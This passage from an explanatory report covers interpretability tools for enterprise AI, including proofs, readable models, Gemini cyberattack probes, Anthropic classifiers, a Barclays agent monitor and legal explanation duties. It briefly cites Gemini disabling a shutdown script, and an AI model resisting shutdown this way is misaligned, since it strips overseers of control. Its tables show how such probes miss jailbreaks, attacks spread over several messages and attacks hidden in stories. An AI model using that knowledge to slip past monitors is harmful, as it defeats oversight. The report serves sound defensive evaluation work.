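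A proof like that shows what a network does without explaining how. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) used interpretability to make proofs shorter. The researchers studied tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved a minimum accuracy for each of 151 separately trained versions. One could prove the exact accuracy by running the model on every possible input. A shorter proof covers many inputs at once by using knowledge of the mechanism, such as the fact that the model attends most to the largest number. The researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees.

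The difficulty grows quickly with size, for several reasons. Each max(0, …) unit can be on or off, so *n* units can give up to 2ⁿ cases:

*2 units: 4 cases; 10 units: 1,024 cases; 300 units: about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases*

Solvers can rule out most cases without examining them, which made the drone networks manageable, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Attention is even harder to verify because it multiplies activations together and uses exponentials, so fixing the cases doesn't reduce it to simple arithmetic. Some advocates of verification therefore want to redesign attention.

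Checking every input is out of the question too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

Gross and colleagues ran into another problem that matters more for interpretability, which is that their explanations left small errors with no apparent pattern. In ordinary use such errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Over many layers, this allowance can become so large that the guarantee is worthless. An SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained would be a very poor starting point for a proof.

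The bank would also have to define its set of inputs precisely. It could do that for a form with boxes for age, income and loan size, but not easily for "any message in which a customer asks for a loan".

### Models built to be readable

If ordinary models are too complex to explain completely, another option is to train models that are easier to explain. Guide Labs took this approach with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026.

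The researchers first built a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. They then placed a *concept module* between the main part of the model and the last step that chooses words. The module represents the model's state as a sum of labelled concepts and a part without labels, which picks up whatever the concepts miss. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score for any token splits up exactly:

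*score for a token = sum of the contributions of the labelled concepts + contribution of everything else*

Suppose the preference for "cannot" in the pensioner's case were 4.5, with 2.0 from "old age", 1.2 from "low income", 0.5 from other concepts and 0.8 from the unlabelled part. Removing "old age" and leaving the rest unchanged would lower the preference to exactly 2.5. This follows from how the model is built, whereas the numbers in an attribution graph are estimates.

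Steerling-8B also learned by filling in masked text, so the bank could mask the customer's age without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

These guarantees cover only part of the computation. The main body of the model, before the concept module, is still a large transformer that nobody programmed. The bank could learn from the exact sum that "old age" contributed 2.0 to this refusal, but not why the earlier layers made that concept so strong, or what they would do with an untested message. The unlabelled part could also contain information about age. Steerling-8B therefore gives better explanations of individual answers, but not a complete account of the model.

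This design appears to have only modest drawbacks. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up less than 1% in the largest models. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, plus another 150 billion in a later stage. It scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

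That comparison mixes the effect of making a model readable with the effect of less training. The researchers isolated the first effect by training models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The penalty was small and did not grow with computing power, while their measures of readability improved. This is evidence against Google DeepMind's view in December 2025 that there was no sign of such methods becoming efficient enough for frontier models. However, Guide Labs chose the measures, and nobody has yet shown that the trend holds for models as large as Claude or GPT-6.

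In November 2025, OpenAI published work on *weight-sparse transformers*, which are trained so that nearly all their weights are zero and each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, the researchers could prune the model to a small circuit that they could understand. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the matching quotation mark. The circuit detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and used attention to copy that information to the end. On average, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

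Ablations showed that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary on the inputs tested, which is strong evidence but not a proof about all inputs.

The computing overhead is far higher than for Steerling-8B. OpenAI estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. It also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method's most complete explanations are therefore of small models that a bank would not use.

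### Which approach has better evidence?

The pragmatic approach has the better record on production models. It has produced believable explanations of why Gemini disabled a shutdown script and why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and developers could act on both. But someone usually has to notice a problem first, or design a test that provokes it.

The ambitious approach has produced complete or nearly complete explanations of very small models. For larger models it has promising partial results, such as Goodfire's evidence that most neurons in some large open models are readable. Cammarata thinks this makes the outlook for the field far better than it seemed. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in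 Cammarata's work. But a list of readable neurons does not come close to explaining how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

A method that gives a satisfying trace for a quarter of prompts can help an investigator, but it is of almost no use to someone who needs a guarantee. On present evidence, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were right to put most of their effort into particular problems. This evidence doesn't show that full explanation is impossible, and Amodei's timeframe of five to ten years has barely begun. Guide Labs' results also suggest that some of the difficulty comes from how developers choose to build models, which they could change.

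Meanwhile, developers describe risks in terms of likelihood. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undiscovered fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and its assessment of their behaviour. It says each argument alone shows only that such a fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together make a strong one, provided they don't share a weakness.

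If the bank needs a guarantee today, it would have to get it from ordinary software around the model. For example, it could use a fixed formula to make the lending decision and have the assistant only pass on the result. A programmer could then prove that the decision doesn't use the customer's age, although the assistant might still explain the decision badly.

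## What can an enterprise use today?

Even if the bank keeps the lending decision in ordinary software, as suggested above, it may want to look inside its assistant to learn whether a customer is trying to misuse it, whether it is about to take a costly action, or why it gave an answer that led to a complaint. The tools already used in products mostly help with the first of these. They detect something in the model's activations, which takes much less evidence than explaining an answer.

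### What each kind of buyer can see

A company's options depend on how it gets its model.

| How the company gets its model | Internal evidence it can obtain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a closed model through an interface | None of its own, only what the provider publishes | Weights, activations and training data |
| Runs an open-weight model | Activations at every layer, and the results of its own interventions | Usually the original training data |
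| Trains its own model | All of the above, plus the training data and earlier versions | Ready-made tools, since nobody else has the model |

If the bank rents its assistant from a provider, the provider may run its own monitors on the model's activations, but the bank sees only that a reply was blocked, not the monitor reading that caused it.

Many companies fall between the second and third rows because they retrain an open-weight model on their own data. They have only the data for the last stage of training, and the public tools fit the model's original version.

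A company that trains its own model can trace a fault to its source, as Anthropic did when it found mismatched Russian replies in its training data. It could also choose a design that is easier to interpret, such as Steerling-8B's.

### Google's probes for Gemini

The best-documented product use is at Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that shaped the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to recognise because security staff ask similar questions for legitimate reasons.

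Having a second language model read every request might double the cost of running the service. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, which fails on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and 20 of them ask for help with an attack. The probe gives those 20 a score of 8 and the rest a score of −1, and it flags anything above zero:

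*average score = (20 × 8 − 99,980 × 1) ÷ 100,000 ≈ −1*

The probe lets the attack through. If it instead averaged over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and took the highest average, it would score the prompt 8 and flag it.

Judging a prompt by its highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to score high by accident. One version of the probe, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

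The researchers chose a probe that takes weighted averages over ten-token stretches, using learned weights, and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts, then tested it on data that differed in several ways, including long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Test | Simple averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
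| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
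| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe was roughly as accurate overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. But it missed over 25% of the attacks that built up over several messages and over 40% of the attacks that another model had hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

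Training on long prompts as well lowered the overall error slightly but cost 22 times as much. The researchers also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best starting point typically gained less than a tenth as much as switching from the simple averaging probe to the best design.

A probe this cheap works best as a first filter. In one arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower weighted error rate than either model alone. The weighting counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A pair could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

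A second stage also helps because real attacks are rare. Suppose a million messages include 100 attacks, and the chosen probe performs as it did on short prompts:

*attacks flagged ≈ 100 × 91.4% ≈ 91*

*harmless messages flagged ≈ 999,900 × 0.7% ≈ 7,000*

Only about 1.3% of the flagged messages would be attacks, so a bank that blocked every flagged message would stop 91 attackers but also block messages from 7,000 legitimate customers.

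### Anthropic's classifiers and other detectors

Anthropic has built a similar system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors Claude's activations while the model writes an answer. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second stage combines the probe's score with the score from a separate language model trained as a classifier.

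The researchers ran the system on live traffic without letting it affect the answers. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas an earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. The new system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it, but none found a single method that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

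Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier picked up partly different signals, so combining them was more robust than using either alone. The low flag rate is good evidence that the system rarely gets in the way of ordinary customers, but we can't tell from it how many real attacks got through, because nobody knows which unflagged exchanges were attacks.

Goodfire has worked with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on detecting personal data. A bank might use such a detector to remove account numbers or addresses before storing a conversation. The bank should compare the detector with an ordinary probe on its own messages, since SAE-based detectors have often done worse.

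All these detectors check whether a model's state resembles states from labelled examples. That is enough to block a request or send it to a person, but it wouldn't show why the assistant refused the pensioner.

### Open tools for open models

To go beyond detection, the bank would need an open-weight model for which somebody has released tools, or the staff to build its own.

| Tool | What it provides | Models covered |
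|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind | SAEs and transcoders | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Neuronpedia | A website for browsing features and their labels, and for trying out steering | Several families of open models, including Gemma |
| Anthropic's released NLAs | Descriptions of activations in English | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B |
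| J++ lens | Words that an activation makes the model more likely to say | Open models, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B |
| Anthropic's circuit-tracing library | Attribution graphs | Popular open-weight models |

Anthropic released the code for the J++ lens along with ready-made lenses. The lens needs only one matrix per layer, so it adds little to the cost of running the model.

Gemma 3 27B is among the models best covered by interpretability tools, with both SAEs and an NLA, but it dates from March 2025. A bank that wants a newer model will often have to wait for others to release tools for it or train its own. The bank would have to decide whether being able to inspect its assistant is worth using a less capable model.

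The computing needs are modest by a bank's standards. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip with some room for its working data. An NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the model, so running it alongside takes at least another 54 gigabytes.

Training new tools costs more, though perhaps less than a buyer would expect. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing for the Gemma 2 9B transcoder and the Gemma-3-27B NLA described earlier would cost:

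*transcoder: 3,844 hours × $3 ≈ $11,500*

*NLA reinforcement learning: 36 hours × 16 chips × $3 ≈ $1,700*

These sums exclude failed attempts, data preparation and the earlier stage of NLA training. Even if the full cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the salaries of the people who do the work.

The skills required vary a lot. An ordinary data science team can train a linear probe once it has labelled examples. Anyone can look up a feature on Neuronpedia, but showing that the feature caused an answer requires someone who can design an intervention, choose a fair control and recognise when the result is an artefact. An inexperienced team could easily produce a persuasive attribution graph and accept more of it than the evidence supports.

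### What to redo when something changes

Probes, SAEs and NLAs are each fitted to a particular set of weights. When the model changes, the directions they rely on may change too, but the tools will still produce readings that look normal.

| What changes | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The provider updates a closed model | Repeat the tests of behaviour, such as varying a customer's age and income |
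| The bank retrains its open-weight model | Test each probe, SAE and NLA on the new version, and retrain those that have got worse |
| The bank moves to another open-weight model | Train or obtain new tools, and repeat the interventions behind any explanation it still relies on |
| Customers send different or longer messages | Test the detectors again, even though the model is the same |

It is easy to forget that a probe can miss attacks when prompts get longer, even if the model hasn't changed. Google's simple probe caught about 86% of short attacks but under 1% of attacks in very long prompts. The bank could create the same problem by letting customers attach a year of bank statements.

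Light retraining doesn't always ruin a tool, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues found with NLAs. But the bank can't know in advance whether its own tools will still work, so it needs a test set to run after every change.

The size of the test set limits what the bank can learn from it. If a detector misses a share *p* of the attacks in a test set of *n* attacks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

*margin ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

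For a miss rate of 8.6%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 50 attacks and about 3 with 300. A test on 50 attacks therefore might not show that an update had doubled the miss rate.

The labelled examples may be the part of the investment that lasts longest, because the bank can use the same messages to train and test a probe on its next model. It would have to discard the old probe's weights.

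### A monitor for agents at Barclays

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, describes a monitoring method in enough detail to show what a bank might gain from looking inside a model. The paper covers agents that can use outside tools, such as a share-price database or an email account. An agent may invent a figure instead of looking it up, or send a message it should not have sent, and logs record these errors only after they happen.

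One monitor for AI agents reads the model's activations just before each step and predicts whether the step needs a tool and, if so, how risky the tool will be. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls a Barclays system of this kind a "research setup", so the bank may not be running it on customers' business.

The researchers built the monitor as follows:

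1. They took records of agents at work from a public dataset by the chipmaker Nvidia and cut each record off just before a step. The dataset gives the correct next action, which shows whether a tool was needed.
2. They sorted 968 tools into three levels of risk, using keywords. The 920 tools that only look things up counted as low risk. Another 27 that create or write something counted as medium, and 21 that handle logins, send messages or run commands counted as high.
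3. They ran the text through two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers and converted the averages into features using public SAEs.
4. They trained one linear probe to predict the need for a tool and another to predict the risk, using between 200 and 2,000 features each.

For comparison, they also trained ordinary probes directly on the activations. On new records from the same dataset, the ordinary probes were more accurate every time:

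| Prediction | GPT-OSS, SAE features | GPT-OSS, ordinary probe | Gemma, SAE features | Gemma, ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this step need a tool? | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Is the tool's risk low, medium or high? | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

Overall accuracy overstates how well the SAE-based probe predicts risk. For GPT-OSS, 876 of the 987 test steps were low risk, so a monitor that always predicted "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe was right only 1.5 percentage points more often. It recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk steps but classified 17 as low risk, the mistake a bank would most want to avoid.

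The prediction about needing a tool was more useful. In a test on 760 recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. It also had a substantial false-alarm rate, wrongly predicting a need for a tool in 225 of 966 steps (23%) on the test records.

### Do the features explain the alarm?

Tatsat and Shater accept that ordinary probes are more accurate. They prefer SAE features because an auditor can see which ones contributed to a warning. That could be a good reason to give up some accuracy, if the auditor can learn something useful from the features.

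The reported labels are not very informative. The main features for predicting that GPT-OSS needs a tool include ones labelled "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". An auditor would learn that the text contained numbers, which they could already see. One of the top risk features for GPT-OSS is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which is hard to connect with risk.

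Gemma's top risk features make more sense, since they concern passwords and logins. But the researchers' list of high-risk tools includes "modifypassword" and "forgotpassword". The probe may have learned to recognise the subject of passwords, which coincided with the "high" label, and might do worse on a risky payment that involves no password.

The researchers also tested the features by removing the most important ones, which they did by setting them to zero. Removing ten features changed the monitor's answer in four of ten steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it in only one of ten for Gemma. As a control, they removed random features, which had a negligible effect. The test was very small, with only ten steps per model.

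This intervention changed the probe's input but not the agent, so it can explain why the monitor raised an alarm but not why the agent decided to use a tool. The paper states this limit and leaves interventions on the agent to future work.

The monitor also had mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers tested it without retraining on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which uses different tools and a different format. Its predictions about whether a tool was needed agreed with the benchmark's answers about 88% of the time for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. Its risk predictions agreed only 46.6% and 43.7% of the time. In one share-trading task, it rated all five steps high risk, although two of them only looked up order or account details.

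Since the researchers assigned risk levels by tool, ordinary software could look up the level when an agent requests a tool and stop the request before it runs. This would be simpler than using a probe and would reproduce their labels without error. A probe would be more useful for judgments that can't be looked up by tool, such as whether a particular payment is suspicious, but someone would have to label examples of suspicious payments first.

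*Beyond the Black Box*, an earlier paper by Tatsat and Shater (2025), is more relevant to the pensioner's complaint. They looked for SAE features that were active on invented examples of biased lending language. Their system flagged a text if these features made up a large enough share of the features active on it. A sentence calling a single mother with irregular income a high risk scored 0.41, while one about assessing income and debt scored 0.25.

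The published table has only five sentences, so it demonstrates the idea but does not show how accurate the method is. The method also measures the language in a text, not the cause of a decision. A letter could refuse the pensioner because of her age without containing any biased wording. The researchers wrote at the time that such methods were "not yet widely known or implemented in real-world financial systems".

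### What a refused customer is entitled to know

The law generally requires explanations of decisions, and a decision involves more than a model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that companies using agents are more likely to comply by reconstructing what the agent received, which tools it called, who approved its actions and what resulted than by showing the agent's chain of thought. The bank should therefore record all of this, whatever interpretability tools it buys.

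Suppose the bank lends in the United States and the European Union as well as Britain. Legislators and regulators have been changing some of the rules described below, so the bank would need to check which version applies on the date of each decision.

**Reasons for refusing credit in the United States.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

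An attribution graph or a list of features would not meet this duty, because neither gives the customer the principal reason in a usable form. A single line could be enough, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but it has to be true. If the assistant refused the pensioner because of her age, a notice citing her income would be wrong, however plausible it sounded. An accurate notice would reveal a more serious problem, since the Act restricts how lenders may consider age.

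An attribution graph could help a bank check its reason for refusing a loan before sending it to the applicant, provided that interventions on the model confirmed the graph. A lending formula that records which requirement the applicant failed would give the bank firmer evidence.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

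This article was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. A lender needs to confirm which date now applies to its system.

Neither a graph of one answer nor a feature list shows whether an employee reviewed the answer or how much weight it carried in the decision. The bank would need to describe the procedure, the assistant's contribution, and the main grounds for the refusal. Evidence from the model's internals could support the bank's account of those grounds.

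The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires the company responsible for an automated decision to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

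The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. That counts against giving the customer an attribution graph, which is more or less a detailed description of steps. A bare list of features would also fail, because the customer couldn't tell from it how the bank used their data to reach the result.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the pensioner, for example, that it would have approved her loan if her income had been £19,000. A bank that rents a closed model can test this claim by changing the income figure and rerunning the whole decision. It would have to run each version several times, because the model can give different answers to the same message.

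If a vendor claims that its method is a trade secret, the ruling would still require the bank to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights. The bank's contract with the vendor should therefore give it access to whatever it might have to submit.

**Bank model-risk guidance.** Supervisors also expect banks to manage the risk that their models are wrong or that staff misuse them. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that banks should examine whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The guidance also covered vendors' models. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own principles in 2023. A bank has to check which guidance its supervisor now applies and whether it covers generative AI.

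Here the reader is a specialist, so an attribution graph or a feature list could serve as supporting evidence. A confirmed graph might show that the assistant reads the income figure from the right document. The graph alone wouldn't satisfy the guidance, because a reviewer would also need to know how often the assistant gets the figure wrong. For a rented model, the bank would have to rely on its own behavioural tests and whatever the provider agrees to disclose.

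### Questions for a vendor

A vendor may offer the bank a product that "explains" its assistant. The bank should ask:

1. Which version of which model did you examine, and is it the one our customers use?
2. Does the product detect a property of the model's state, or does it identify the cause of an answer? If it identifies causes, what happened when you changed that cause inside the model?
3. How much better is it than an ordinary probe, or than changing the customer's details and asking again?
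4. How often does it miss a case or raise a false alarm on our own messages, including the longest ones?
5. For what share of answers does it give no explanation, or one that later proved wrong?
6. What do you have to retrain and retest when the model changes, how long does that take, and who pays?
7. Can our auditors repeat your tests, and will you give them what a court or regulator might ask to see?
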